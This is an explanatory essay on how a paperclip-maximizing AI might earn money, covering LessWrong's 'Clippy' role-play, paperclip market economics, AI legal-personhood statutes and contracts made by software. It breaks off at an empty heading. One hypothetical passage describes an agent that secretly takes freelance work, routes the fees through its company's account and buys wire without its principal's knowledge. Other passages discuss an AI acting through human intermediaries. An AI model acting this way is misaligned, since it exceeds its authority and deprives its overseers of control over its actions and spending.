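# How a paperclip-making AI could earn money: legal standing, trust and access to markets

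## The paperclip maker that needs money

A paperclip maximizer is an imagined AI whose only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in 2003, and it has become the standard example of a machine that is very good at achieving a goal nobody would endorse. The goal is deliberately silly and contains no greed or malice, so the machine does everything else only as a means to more paperclips.

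A paperclip-making AI would probably look for money. Paperclips take steel wire, machines to bend it, electricity and a building, all of which already have owners. An AI that cannot take these things has to buy them. The same holds for an AI whose goal is to cure malaria or prove theorems, since it too runs on electricity and computing time that other people sell. Writers on AI risk therefore call money an instrumental goal, meaning that it is useful for almost any final goal because it can be exchanged for almost anything else. This argument shows that money would help, but not that a given AI would pursue it, and an AI strong enough to seize a steelworks would have little need for money. The argument also applies only to AI agents, which take actions over many steps, such as sending orders or payments, rather than only answering questions.

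The argument also assumes that the AI could get money and keep it. Most tellings of the story pass over this stage. In *Universal Paperclips*, Frank Lantz's 2017 browser game, the player is the AI. Customers buy the clips from the start without asking who made them, and nobody ever asks the AI for a tax number. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* describes the game's later stages, in which "HypnoDrones" advertise by some unexplained method and bring the world under the AI's control, followed by self-copying space probes.

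### Clippy on LessWrong

A user of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the risks of AI, once tried to think through the missing stage. For several years the user posted as "Clippy", a paperclip-making AI who wanted help from humans. In 2010 and 2011, much of that help concerned money.

Readers thought Clippy was a human playing a part. One gave three reasons: nobody at the time knew how to build an AI that could hold such conversations, many people enjoy this sort of role-play, and Clippy had done nothing that a bright person with an internet connection couldn't do. The first reason no longer holds. Others suspected that a particular forum member was behind Clippy, or the Singularity Institute, an AI risk charity to which Clippy had reportedly given $1,000. The episode therefore doesn't show what an AI can earn, but it is useful as a rehearsal, because the person behind Clippy had to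 imagine where a machine would get stuck, and readers had to respond as if they were the landlords, employers and traders it would meet.

Clippy first earned money through online contract work, by its own account. It said that the $1,000 was nearly all the money it had and that getting access to it had taken a great deal of effort. Another user, Kevin, who had a long-running bargain with Clippy over future paperclips, told it that a programmer who knew Python and Django could charge $100 an hour. Clippy replied that it could program well, but in a language of its own. It also tried to sell a service that it said only a non-human could offer. It argued that humans waste effort proving to each other that they are trustworthy, and that they should instead register their promises with an enforcer no human could sway. It offered to do this job for about $50,000.

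In *All of Clippy's Comments + Replies*, Clippy raised some smaller schemes in passing. It asked to exchange its forum karma, the points readers award for good comments, for US dollars, "or a loan or whatever the term is". A reader answered that he had bought a small number of paperclips on its behalf. When someone advertised web design work at an hourly rate, Clippy asked why the job did not pay by the piece. The reply was that designers distrust such terms because a client can commission several designers, keep the best design and pay the others nothing.

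Paperclips hardly came up as a source of income. Clippy once asked whether it could post about paperclip discounts and was told that very few users cared about paperclips. The closest thing to an offer from the trade was a joke by a reader who claimed to run a factory that melted down surplus paperclips to make cars and other useful products. The reader invited Clippy to apply as a mechanical engineer to gain resources for making more paperclips.

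Bitcoin looked like a better option. It is a digital currency that runs without a bank, and in 2011 anyone with a computer could "mine" it by competing to solve a computing puzzle for a reward in new coins. Clippy started a discussion titled "Making money with Bitcoin?", which Bitcoin Archive's *Wei Dai clarifies his connection to Bitcoin and begins mining* (2011) dates to 25 February 2011. Mining appealed to Clippy partly because it had spare computing time. Clippy also pointed out that mining would let it avoid financial institutions, which would ask for its social security number.

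One reader who replied had a laptop that would win a block of 50 coins every 39 days on average, or about 1.3 coins a day. A coin then cost less than $2, so the laptop would bring in under $2.60 a day before electricity. The same reader thought a coin was worth $25, guessing that Bitcoin had a 0.05% chance of replacing a national currency and would then trade at $5,000. (Those figures give $2.50; the reader had misplaced a decimal point.) Wei Dai, a cryptographer whose earlier design for digital money the Bitcoin paper cites, answered that anyone who valued a coin at $25 should buy some with cash.

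That was sound advice for a human, but Clippy had neither cash nor anywhere to keep it. Another reader assumed that there was no convenient way to turn bitcoins into ordinary money, and asked what Clippy expected to do with them besides donate to the Free Software Foundation. The idea did turn out very well as an investment for Dai, who bought a graphics card for mining after the discussion. Bitcoin Archive notes that he later described turning about $300 into a six-figure sum. Unlike Clippy, he had a legal name and a bank account, so he could sell his coins.

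In a June 2012 post on the same forum, *Less Wrong used to like Bitcoin before it was cool*, betterthanwell recalled Clippy's observation that Bitcoin seemed to make it easier for software agents to earn money and get humans to do jobs for them, and asked whether that would be a problem if it were true.

In a later post, Clippy announced that it now had enough knowledge and savings to move its "humanoid robot" into human society, and it asked for a place to live and a job. It wanted somewhere cheap in a large American or Canadian city, preferably with a housemate who knew it from the forum, so that it would have a street address and what it called "street cred". It wrote that it could do engineering or programming, and that work done entirely online would still suit it.

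The request for a spare room fits what had happened so far. Clippy had found some work and had some online income, but it still lacked an address to write on a form and a human who would vouch for it.

The answers soon turned to trust. One reader asked whether her pans and appliances would be safe. Clippy offered a deposit equal to the replacement cost of every metal object in the house, which she could keep if anything vanished. She objected, with good reason, that the missing metal might be a neighbor's car, and that wiring torn out of a wall costs far more to repair than the wire is worth and could injure someone. Clippy answered that stripping a host's house would be a bad trade because it would lose the host, and that there were other houses to strip. The reader replied that if she stole or broke a financial agreement, the victim could sue her or have her jailed, and either would hurt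 her. She doubted that anyone could sue Clippy, which could leave town and set up its robot under another name, and she thought jail would mean little to something that could build a second robot.

Clippy later reported that two users had written privately to discuss arrangements. But another user, wedrifid, accused Clippy of running several accounts and lying about them, and promised to vote down everything it wrote until it abandoned the account.

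### What an earner needs

Clippy's difficulties fall under five requirements, which apply equally to humans and companies. People rarely notice them because most adults meet all five without trying.

1. Something to sell. An earner needs a good or a service for which somebody will pay more than it costs to supply. Clippy had computing time and some skill at programming, and it had paperclips, for which the forum had no demand.
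2. The legal capacity to own and contract. This comes with legal personhood, the status of being able to hold legal rights and duties, such as owning, owing, contracting and answering a lawsuit, which humans and companies have. An entity without it can hand over a paperclip and receive a coin, but in law it owns neither, and its promise to deliver more is not a contract.
3. A place to hold money. Income has to sit somewhere between a sale and the next purchase, and a bank will want to know whose it is. A digital wallet does without the bank, but its owner still has to find sellers who accept what is in it.
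4. A willing counterparty. The counterparty is the other side of a trade, and it must prefer the deal on offer to no deal at all. Price matters here, but so does any doubt about who or what is making the offer, as Clippy found with its deposit.
5. Enforcement. When the other side fails to pay or deliver, an earner needs some way to make good the loss, whether through a court, a platform's complaints process or the threat of a bad reputation. The need runs in both directions, since people hesitate to deal with someone against whom they could enforce nothing.

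Meeting one of these needs does not meet the others. Bitcoin offered Clippy a place to hold money but no way to enforce agreements, a problem human users had too. In the comments under betterthanwell's post, the writer Gwern described a recent scam on Silk Road, an online drug market that ran on bitcoins. The market used escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money and releases it when the agreed condition is met. A large vendor persuaded buyers to release their payments before anything had arrived, then disappeared with roughly $100,000 or more. Bitcoin had worked as designed, but the buyers could hardly go to court over illegal drug purchases.

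The five also differ in how much they depend on the AI's abilities. An AI that is better at engineering has more to sell, but it is much less clear that it is any closer to owning things or having a bank account, because those depend on what the law allows and what other people will agree to.

### Three cases

How much the requirements limit the AI depends on who its principal is, if it has one. In law, a principal is the person or company that an agent acts for and that is bound by what the agent does. There are three cases, depending on the AI's principal, and an argument that is sound for one is often wrong for another.

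The first case is an AI working for a principal, such as an agent that an office supplies company uses to sell paperclips online. The company owns the stock and the bank account, customers contract with the company, and the company can sue them if they do not pay. This arrangement meets all five requirements before the agent sends its first message. However, the earnings belong to the company, and the agent "earns" them only in the sense that a vending machine does. If the agent's goal is more paperclips, the income serves that goal only to the extent that the company spends it on wire to make them.

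Suppose that the same agent also takes on freelance programming, has the fees paid into the company's account and uses them to order extra wire, and that nobody at the company, its principal, has noticed. From outside this looks like ordinary business, with a real firm's name on the invoice and a real account behind it. But the company has not consented, and whether a customer can hold it to a deal that no human there knew about is a question for contract law. The arrangement also lasts only until somebody at the company sees the payments on the bank statement.

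Clippy claimed to be in the remaining position, an AI with no principal. It told the forum that humans who wanted more paperclips had built it, but that they were long gone by the time it could examine its own code. Such an AI has nobody's name to trade under. Unless the law comes to treat it as a person, it needs an intermediary, a human or company to hold accounts, sign or trade for it where it cannot do so in its own name. Clippy received several such offers. One reader bought paperclips for it, and another, in the Bitcoin discussion, thought he could get it a poker account with a little money in it.

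A principal gives the AI its task and answers for the result, whereas an intermediary may be taking its instructions from the AI. A bank or a court may have trouble telling them apart, because either way the account is in a human's name. An AI can also move from one case to another. If the office supplies company stopped checking its agent's orders, or went out of business with the server rent paid to the end of the year, the software would go on selling paperclips.

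## What paperclip output would earn

Having something to sell seems to be the easiest of the five requirements for a paperclip-making AI to meet, though its capacity to make clips only limits how many it can sell. Its income is the number of clips people buy multiplied by the price, minus the cost of wire, power, freight and waiting for payment. Real figures or reasonable estimates exist for most of these, and the resulting income is surprisingly small.

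### A small market

In 1994 the United States imposed an antidumping duty on paperclips from China, an extra import tax on goods that foreign firms sell at less than fair value. That roughly means less than they charge at home or less than the goods cost to make. The U.S. International Trade Commission, the federal agency that judges whether such imports harm American producers, has reviewed the duty every five or six years since. According to its April 2023 review, the United States imported 521 million clips from all countries in 2021, worth $1.88 million. That is $3.60 per thousand, or 36 cents for a box of 100. If an AI had replaced all of those imports at the same price and made its clips for nothing, it would have earned less than $2 million that year.

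Volumes used to be larger and prices lower. In 1993 Chinese exporters sent 4.9 billion clips to the United States and received about $4.5 million for them, or 92 cents per thousand.

American factories supply most of the US paperclip market, but the U.S. International Trade Commission keeps their output confidential, so outsiders have to estimate the market's size. In its original investigation of November 1994, the Commission put the Chinese share at between a third and 40% of US consumption, which implies that Americans bought between 12 and 15 billion clips in 1993. They buy fewer now because offices use less paper, and the pandemic made the decline worse. By 2021 only two American producers remained, ACCO and Victor Technology. Worldwide exports in the customs category that covers paperclips and other office goods came to $273 million that year.

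### What happens when output doubles

Few people use more paperclips because they have become cheaper. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought divided by the percentage change in price. An elasticity of −0.4 means a 10% price cut raises the quantity sold by only about 4%.

The same relation gives the price drop needed to sell a larger quantity. If the elasticity ε is constant, doubling the quantity multiplies the price by 2^(1/ε). With an illustrative elasticity of −0.4, the multiplier is 2^(−2.5), or about 0.177. Revenue is price times quantity, so it falls to 2 × 0.177, or about 35% of what it was, while sellers as a group pay for twice as much wire.

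Real estimates are a little more favorable. In an August 2017 review, staff of the U.S. International Trade Commission suggested a price elasticity of −0.5 to −1.0 for American paperclip demand.

| Elasticity of demand | Price after quantity doubles | Revenue after quantity doubles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 (illustration) | 18% of before | 35% of before |
| −0.5 (staff estimate, low end) | 25% of before | 50% of before |
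| −1.0 (staff estimate, high end) | 50% of before | unchanged |

The staff had ordinary price changes in mind, and doubling supply would change prices far more, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Still, the industry as a whole would not earn more by doubling its output at any value in the range.

A small producer is in a better position. If an AI with 1% of the market doubles its output while its rivals' output stays the same, total supply rises by 1% and the price falls by about 2%, assuming a demand elasticity of −0.5. The AI's revenue nearly doubles. A small workshop's revenue therefore rises almost in proportion to its capacity, but this effect weakens as the workshop grows.

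The American industry had some experience of this in the early 1990s. ACCO, by far the largest US maker, responded to cheap Chinese clips by cutting its prices and focusing its sales effort on a clip made of thinner wire. The Commission found that American shipments rose each year from 1991 to 1993, while the average value of a clip kept falling. The industry made operating losses in 1991 and 1992, a small profit in 1993 and another loss in the first half of 1994.

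### Undercutting the other makers

An AI might instead aim to take over existing sales by making clips more cheaply than anyone else. Marginal cost, the cost of making one more clip, matters here because a producer that sells below it loses money on every sale.

As a second illustration, suppose buyers want 10 billion clips a year, and each clip costs the AI $0.002 to make and every rival $0.004. By charging just under $0.004, the AI takes every sale and earns just under $0.002 a clip, or at most about $20 million a year. Charging more would bring its rivals back, and new ones could enter the market cheaply. ACCO told the Commission that the trading site Alibaba listed clip-making machines for as little as $5,000. Even if the AI could make clips for nothing, its profit would stay below $40 million a year.

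Real market figures suggest that the $20 million estimate is high. Ten billion clips is fewer than Americans bought in 1993 but probably more than they buy today. The rivals' assumed cost of $4 per thousand is above the average import price in 2021. Imports from Colombia that year were priced at $1.91 per thousand, below the AI's assumed cost, though they totaled only 86 million clips.

Rivals would also keep producing at lower prices than the example assumes. ACCO and its competitors use machines that can make only paperclips, so an owner who has already paid for one will keep it running as long as the price covers wire, wages and power. If those costs came to $0.003 a clip, the AI would have to charge less than that, and its profit would drop to about $10 million.

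### Wire, stock and shelf space

It is unclear where a clever AI would find large savings. Labor offers few, since ACCO said in 1994 that two employees could run its entire clip-forming operation. The largest cost is raw material. A clip weighs about 0.73 grams, so at an assumed wire price of $1,500 a tonne, the steel in a thousand clips costs about $1.10. With better engineering, the AI could reduce scrap or use thinner wire, as ACCO did, but it would still need wire for every clip.

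Ten billion clips need about 7,300 tonnes of steel, a small order for an industry whose output is measured in millions of tonnes. A maximizer would keep making more. Arun points out in *Let's make paperclips!* that a world committed to making paperclips would need extraordinary quantities of steel and new ways to extract and process raw materials. At that scale, an AI that still had to buy its steel on the open market would raise the price of wire and lower the price of clips.

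The AI would also have to spend money well before it received any. American producers sell mainly from stock and deliver in about ten days, and the usual terms in 1994 gave customers 30 days to pay. The AI in the second illustration has costs of $20 million a year. If it kept 60 days' worth of clips in stock and then waited 30 days for payment, it would need about $4.9 million of working capital, the money tied up between paying suppliers and being paid by customers. Firms often borrow this money against their stock and unpaid invoices, which requires a lender willing to deal with them. The AI could start smaller, but even a $5,000 machine costs five times the $1,000 that Clippy described as nearly all its money.

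The biggest buyers of paperclips are large discount chains that sell office supplies. They tend to order clips along with staplers, binders and other goods, which puts a firm that sells only clips at a disadvantage. Importers also have a reason to combine orders, since paperclips can bring a shipping container up to its maximum weight. Five of the seven purchasers that answered the Commission's questions in 2017 required suppliers to qualify before buying from them, which took between 30 and 120 days. None reported that a supplier had failed, so qualifying seems to be easy for an established firm. But purchasers cared about more than price, and all seven rated availability, consistency and reliability of supply as very important, while a newcomer has no record on any of these.

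### What the duty does to a foreign seller

A factory in China would also face US antidumping duties. The US Commerce Department set rates of 46.01%, 57.64% and 60.70% of the value of the clips for three Chinese exporters, and 126.94% for all others. A new seller would ordinarily start at the 126.94% rate. The American importer pays the duty, so it counts the duty as part of the price when comparing suppliers.

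Chinese paperclips had an average import value of $3.87 per thousand in 2021, and the highest duty rate would raise their cost to $8.78. Taiwanese clips, which are not subject to this duty, were imported at $3.96. The duty would also eliminate the AI's advantage in the second illustration. If the AI sold its clips from China at their cost of $0.002 each, an American importer would pay about $0.0045 per clip, more than the rivals' $0.004.

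Chinese producers are the clearest case of capacity without income. The American firms that asked for the duty estimated that China could make 10 to 12 billion clips a year, nearly as many as Americans bought. After the duty took effect, Chinese shipments to the United States fell from 4.9 billion clips in 1993 to 164 million in 1998, although the machines were as fast as before. Shipments from other countries nearly tripled over the same period, replacing part of the lost trade. Chinese sales later recovered to more than a billion a year before declining again, but by 2016 almost all the clips that importers reported buying from China were in less common shapes, outside the three standard sizes.

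An AI could avoid the duty by building its factory in Taiwan or Ohio. Trade policy would still affect a factory in either place, and it changes often. In 2022, for example, the United States charged an additional 25% duty on steel wire from many countries but not on finished paperclips, which put an American factory using foreign wire at a disadvantage.

### When a paperclip maximizer would sell

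A paperclip maximizer can sell paperclips without working against its goal, which is for them to exist. A clip in a customer's drawer exists just as much as one in the AI's warehouse. By selling it, the AI loses only the chance to protect it from people who will straighten or recycle it.

Let d be the share of sold clips that customers eventually destroy, p the price after selling costs and c the cost of making another clip. If the AI keeps a clip safe, it has one clip. If it sells the clip, 1 − d clips survive on average and the money pays for p/c new ones. The AI should therefore sell when the sale pays for more clips than customers destroy on average, which is when p/c is greater than d.

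Any profitable sale passes this test, because d cannot be more than 1. Many unprofitable sales pass it too. If customers destroy a fifth of the clips they buy, the AI gains by selling at any price above a fifth of its cost. Unlike most competitors, it would be willing to sell at a loss indefinitely. If it exported clips at such prices, it would be doing what antidumping duties are meant to offset.

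However, the test leaves out other paperclip makers. If ACCO makes one fewer clip for every clip the AI sells, the sale itself adds no clips to the world, and the AI gains only if the money pays for more than one replacement. The price then has to exceed the cost of making a clip, so the AI needs a profit like any other firm. In the second illustration, taking over the market adds no clips directly. The gain comes from the $20 million, which would pay for another 10 billion clips a year at $0.002 each. The AI would do best to store those, since selling them would make the price collapse.

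The formula values a dollar at the number of clips it buys today. An AI that planned further ahead could spend the dollar on a better factory and get more clips later, so it would be more willing to sell in its early years than the formula suggests. It would have no reason to sell once there was nothing left it wanted to buy.

### Selling the skill instead

If selling clips mostly displaces other people's clips, a maximizer would rather earn its money from something else. An AI that could halve the cost of such a mature product could probably find savings in springs, screws and car parts too. How much this general skill would earn is a guess, but probably far more than clips would. A better process is worth the saving per unit multiplied by the number of units, and the saving on a paperclip is a fraction of a cent. If the AI cut costs by 1% for a hypothetical manufacturer that spends $10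 billion a year on production, and received a fifth of the saving, it would earn $20 million a year without having to buy wire. That equals its profit from the entire paperclip market in the second illustration.

Clips are much easier to sell than production improvements, though. A shop can open a box, check that the clips hold paper and pay a month later, and a bad batch costs it little. A manufacturer that wants a better production line has to show the AI its drawings and cost records, stop its machines during the changes and wait months to find out whether they save money. If a redesigned brake part fails two years later, somebody has to pay for the recall.

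The AI would also take risks. A client that has seen the improved process can keep using it without paying, and a fee based on savings depends on the client's own accounts. The AI could limit these risks by selling its skill in small pieces, such as a single drawing for a fixed fee, but it would give up most of the money. Human engineering firms handle larger jobs through multi-year contracts with staged payments, confidentiality terms, warranties and a right to inspect the client's books. Such a contract is worth signing only if each side can take the other to court.

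## Legal standing: who can own, owe and sue

A business needs legal personhood to sue a client or be sued. In 1909 the American jurist John Chipman Gray defined a person as a subject of legal rights and duties, and he supposed that having either would be enough. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, calls this the orthodox theory. It sets no test of biology or intelligence, so a legislature could make an elephant or a computer a legal person by giving it a single right.

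The theory that legal persons are those who have rights conflicts with how courts treat babies or dogs, depending on what rights protect. Some philosophers say rights protect a person's choices. Babies cannot make the relevant choices, so they would have no rights and would not be persons, yet courts treat them as persons. Others say rights protect interests. Cruelty laws protect dogs' interests, so dogs would be persons, but courts have refused to treat animals as persons.

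The legal scholar Visa Kurki therefore describes personhood as a bundle of separate capacities. No single one is necessary or sufficient, and an entity counts as a person when it has enough of them. Kurki's long list includes protection from bodily harm and not being somebody else's property. Five capacities matter most to anyone trying to earn money, and in the United States they are distributed roughly as follows:

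| | Own property | Make contracts | Sue and be sued | Owe tax | Be punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Young child | Yes | Yes, but can usually back out | Through an adult | Yes | Generally not |
| Company | Yes | Yes, through its agents | Yes | Yes | Fines, but not prison |
| Dog | Only through a trust for its care | No | No | No | No |
| AI system | No | No | No | No | No |

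"Legal standing" here means being legally able to own, owe or sue, as a transaction requires. Lawyers often use the phrase more narrowly, to mean the right to bring a particular case.

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) defines moral status as a question of what we owe to an entity, whereas legal agency concerns who can hold rights, make contracts and answer for harm. Many people think we owe something to dogs because they can suffer, but a dog cannot own property. Companies can, even though people don't think of them as having feelings. A legislature could likewise let an AI own property without deciding that it was conscious, and proof that it was conscious would not by itself get it a bank account.

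Intelligence doesn't determine who can own property either. A newborn can inherit a steelworks, but a program that could run it better than its managers cannot own anything. Control doesn't confer ownership. A thief doesn't own the car he steals, and an AI that knows the password to a company's account doesn't own the money in it, even if it can move that money around, perhaps for years.

### The law on AI today

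No major jurisdiction treats an AI system as a person, though there are proposals for reform, including one in Argentina. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) compares the European Union, the United States and China, and finds that all three prefer to regulate the people and firms that build and use AI. The EU came closest to a change in 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", but the idea lost support, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 contains nothing like it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that AI is an object everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. When an object such as a car causes harm, courts normally look for a person responsible for it.

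The best-known rulings concern patents. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents in many countries and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU and Switzerland all turned him down. Brensing notes that they gave much the same reason, that only a human can be an inventor. The American statute defines an inventor as an "individual", and a federal appeals court held in 2022 that this means a human. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in 2023. South Africa did grant a patent, but its patent office checks little beyond the paperwork.

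In these rulings, the judges were interpreting the word "inventor" in patent statutes. They did not have to decide whether a machine could own a patent, because Thaler wanted the patents for himself, as the machine's owner.

Judges have given broader reasons in cases about animals. In 2014 a New York appeals court refused to treat a chimpanzee as a person, partly because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. An AI with no money would face a similar objection, since it could not pay damages. However, Liebman points out that infants cannot bear legal duties either. Courts have also repeatedly said that legislatures should decide whether to make this kind of change.

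Legislators have mostly worried that if an AI could be held liable in its own name, the firm that deployed it might try to shift liability to the AI. California has blocked one way of doing this. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, under a rule summarized in National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

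### State laws against AI personhood

Four US states deny AI legal personhood by statute. Idaho was the first, in 2022. Its statute, as quoted in Counsel Stack's *Personhood Status*, provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". Utah followed with the Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024), under which a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" artificial intelligence or ten other categories, including land, plants and weather.

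North Dakota and Tennessee instead changed their definitions of "person." Under the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, passed in 2023, the word "person" in the state's code "does not include" artificial intelligence. Tennessee's version, which became law in April 2026 according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025), also excludes algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine." Liebman notes that North Dakota's definition guides how statutes are read but, unlike the Idaho and Utah laws, does not forbid anyone to grant personhood. In principle, a judge there could therefore still treat an AI as a person where no statute was involved.

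All four laws were on the books in late 2026. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has sued over Utah's, arguing in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the law is vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). That article also criticizes such laws for having no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing new science. A later legislature can repeal them but is not obliged to look at the question again, so the article overstates the problem when it says they settle the question permanently.

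None of the four laws expressly stops an AI from owning property or running a company. A separate ban on ownership is hardly necessary, since Utah, for example, defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or any other person, and ownership is one of those rights. Some bills that have not passed do contain express bans. Ohio's House Bill 469 would prohibit AI systems from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). It was still pending in June 2026. A Missouri bill listed by BillTrack50 (2026) had similar bans on owning property and leading companies, but the legislature did not pass it in its 2026 session.

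Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a simpler ban on AI personhood, but the bill then stalled. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. He also wanted to prevent people from using AI to avoid accountability. In September 2026 a Kentucky legislator announced a bill with a similar aim. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) says the bill is meant to stop AI from being a shield against criminal liability.

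The sponsor of Utah's bill said that it identified personhood with being human, "and that's it". The enacted law does not go that far, because its list of things denied personhood leaves out companies. Idaho's law expressly preserves the status of companies and other entities that the state recognized before July 2022. Neither law mentions companies whose decisions come from software.

### A child, a company, a ship and a slave

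The distinction between owning, owing and suing is clearest when somebody fails to pay. Suppose a ten-year-old buys $50 of wire on credit, bends it into paperclips and sells a few at school. She owns the wire and the clips. The supplier is bound by the sale, but in most American states she can cancel it, because minors can back out of most contracts other than those for necessaries such as food. She would normally have to return any wire she had left. The supplier usually cannot collect the rest of the money from her parents unless one of them signed for the debt.

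If a company buys the wire, it owns the wire and owes the supplier for it. The supplier can claim against everything the company owns, but normally not against what its shareholders own, even if they are very rich and the company has only $100 in the bank. A careful supplier will therefore ask a new company for cash in advance or a personal guarantee. The company has rights of its own, but it needs humans to sign for it and appear in court.

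When a shipowner does not pay for repairs, the shipyard can sue the ship by name, and a court can seize and sell it. American lawyers have long called the ship the defendant, and Liebman counts ships among the few things other than corporations that US law recognizes as persons. Alexander and colleagues disagree. They describe such suits as a way to reach property when its owner is absent or unknown, and give the example of a case against some "Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness". Their account better fits what happens to the money. The shipyard is paid from the sale, and anything left over goes to the owner and other creditors. If the sale brings in too little, the shipyard needs a separate claim against the owner to recover the rest. The ship also cannot own its cargo or sue a customer for freight.

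A court could treat an AI's computer in much the same way, seizing and selling it to pay a debt. That might help a creditor but would not give the AI any income.

Roman slaves are the closest historical parallel to an AI agent with a budget, though they were humans whom the law treated as property. A master could let a slave trade with a fund called a *peculium*, which might include money, stock and other slaves. The slave managed the fund as his own in practice, but it legally belonged to the master, who could take it back.

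Creditors could not effectively sue the slave, so Roman magistrates let them sue the master. How much they could recover depended on the master's part in the business. Suppose the fund was worth 1,000 coins, all of it trading stock, and the slave owed 900 to a wire seller and 300 to the master. In the ordinary action on the fund, the master deducted his own 300 first, so the seller could get at most 700. If the master had known about the trading, the seller could insist that the stock be divided in proportion to the debts, with 750 going to the seller and 250 to the master. If the master had ordered the purchase, or had put the slave in charge of a shop that bought the wire, the master owed the full 900.

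The *peculium* shows that someone who owns nothing can run a business, and that outsiders will deal with him on credit. But it worked because they could sue his master. The master had a reason to allow it, since he kept the fund and its profits.

Legal systems have also imposed duties on people while denying them rights. In an 1859 American case, Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that an enslaved woman was a "person" whom a court could punish for stealing mail, although the law also treated her as property. A legislature could likewise make an AI liable for damages without letting it own anything. Creditors would gain little from this, because the AI would have no assets to seize.

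### Solum's AI trustee

The legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) whether an AI could serve as a trustee. A trustee holds legal title to property and manages it for someone else's benefit. The role requires most of the rights and duties of a legal person, since a trustee owns property, makes contracts, sues and can be sued.

In Solum's story, a human trustee at first takes an AI's advice on investments. Later the AI buys and sells the shares, pays the beneficiaries and keeps the accounts, while the human does little more than sign documents. Finally, somebody setting up a new trust leaves out the human, perhaps to save the fee or to avoid the risk of embezzlement. The law would then have to decide whether an AI could be the trustee.

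One objection to an AI serving as a trustee is that it could not take responsibility. A trustee who mismanages a trust must compensate the beneficiaries, and the AI has no money of its own. Solum answered that it could be insured. The AI also could not go to prison. Solum replied that the threat of punishment is meant to deter theft, so a trustee that could not steal would not need it. Companies already serve as trustees, and they cannot go to prison either.

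The answer about insurance holds as long as an insurer can estimate the risk. The answer about theft assumes the AI has no use for the money, but a paperclip maximizer could spend a trust fund on wire. Deterrence matters a great deal for such a trustee, and it is hard to know what would deter it apart from losing the chance to make more clips.

The other main objection Solum considered was that an AI might lack the judgment a trustee needs. Trustees face situations the trust's founder never imagined, and may have to decide whether a beneficiary's need is genuine or whether to settle a lawsuit. Solum thought that an AI could start with simple trusts that left it little discretion, and that a human could step in when something unusual happened. This makes the AI's position less clear, because a human who decides all the difficult questions looks rather like the trustee. But Solum treated competence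 largely as a practical matter, to be settled by how well AIs perform.

Brensing notes that the article predates modern machine learning and gives limited guidance on putting the idea into practice. Since it was published, AI has made far more progress on judgment than on responsibility. A more capable program can handle a wider range of trusts, but it still has nothing of its own to pay damages with. In Idaho or Utah, a court would have no power to recognize an AI as a person who could hold the title, even if it found the AI perfectly competent.

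### A million paperclips and no principal

If an AI with no principal makes a million paperclips, the AI does not own them, but someone else probably does. The paperclips would be worth about $3,600 at the average US import price for 2021.

The paperclips most likely belong to whoever owned the wire. Roman lawyers disagreed about who owned a thing made from someone else's materials, and the emperor Justinian settled on a compromise. The maker owned the new thing unless it could be turned back into its materials. Wine therefore belonged to the person who made it, even from someone else's grapes, while a bronze pot belonged to the owner of the bronze because it could be melted down. A paperclip can be unbent into wire, so under this rule it would belong to the wire's owner. American courts are more likely to ask whether the maker acted in good faith and how much value the work added. Under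 either approach, a maker can gain from the work only if it is able to own things.

If the AI paid for the wire, ownership of the paperclips depends on whose money it used and whether the purchase was a valid contract. The owner of the machines might also have a claim, much as the owner of a cow owns its calf. Thaler used a similar argument to claim inventions made by his machine, DABUS, but the UK Supreme Court rejected it because inventions are not physical things. The argument would have a better chance with paperclips, which are physical.

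An AI's equipment can still have an owner after the AI loses its principal. If the office supplies company using the agent went out of business, its wire and machines would go to its creditors or shareholders. In England, the Crown takes whatever a company still owns when it is dissolved. The clips would be ownerless only in an unusual case, for example if the AI had made them from scrap wire that people had thrown away, and nobody had a claim through the machines or the building. Abandoned goods generally belong to the first person who takes them and intends to keep them.

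If a stranger then drives off with the million clips, their owner, if they have one, could report a theft and sue to get them back. If nobody owned the clips, the stranger may have trespassed but has probably stolen nothing, and now owns them. The AI has no claim in either case. A human can have a claim even without proving ownership. In an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice kept the stones. The boy sued and won, because a finder has a better right than anyone except the true owner. An AI whose robot was holding a box of paperclips could not rely on that rule. It could lock the warehouse, but if someone took the clips anyway, it would need an owner to go to court.

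A customer who bought the clips would have problems as well. A seller can generally pass on only the rights it has, so the owner of the wire might later demand the clips back. Few people would go to court over one box, but a discount chain ordering the whole million would want to know who was selling them and who would give it a refund if they turned out to be brittle.

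## Contracts made by software

Software can make a contract that binds its user without itself being a party to it. Judges settled this for machines much simpler than an AI. In an English case of 1971, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a car park makes an offer by setting up a ticket machine ready to take money, and a driver accepts by paying. The contract is between the owner and the driver, even though the owner may not know the driver exists.

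Contracts made by software can be binding because contract law mostly goes by what people's words and conduct would mean to a reasonable observer, and much less by what they are thinking. A shop with an online order form appears willing to sell, so it can't get out of a sale on the grounds that the shopkeeper was asleep. An AI agent that haggles over the price is a harder case because no human chose its offers.

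### How the law finds a person behind the software

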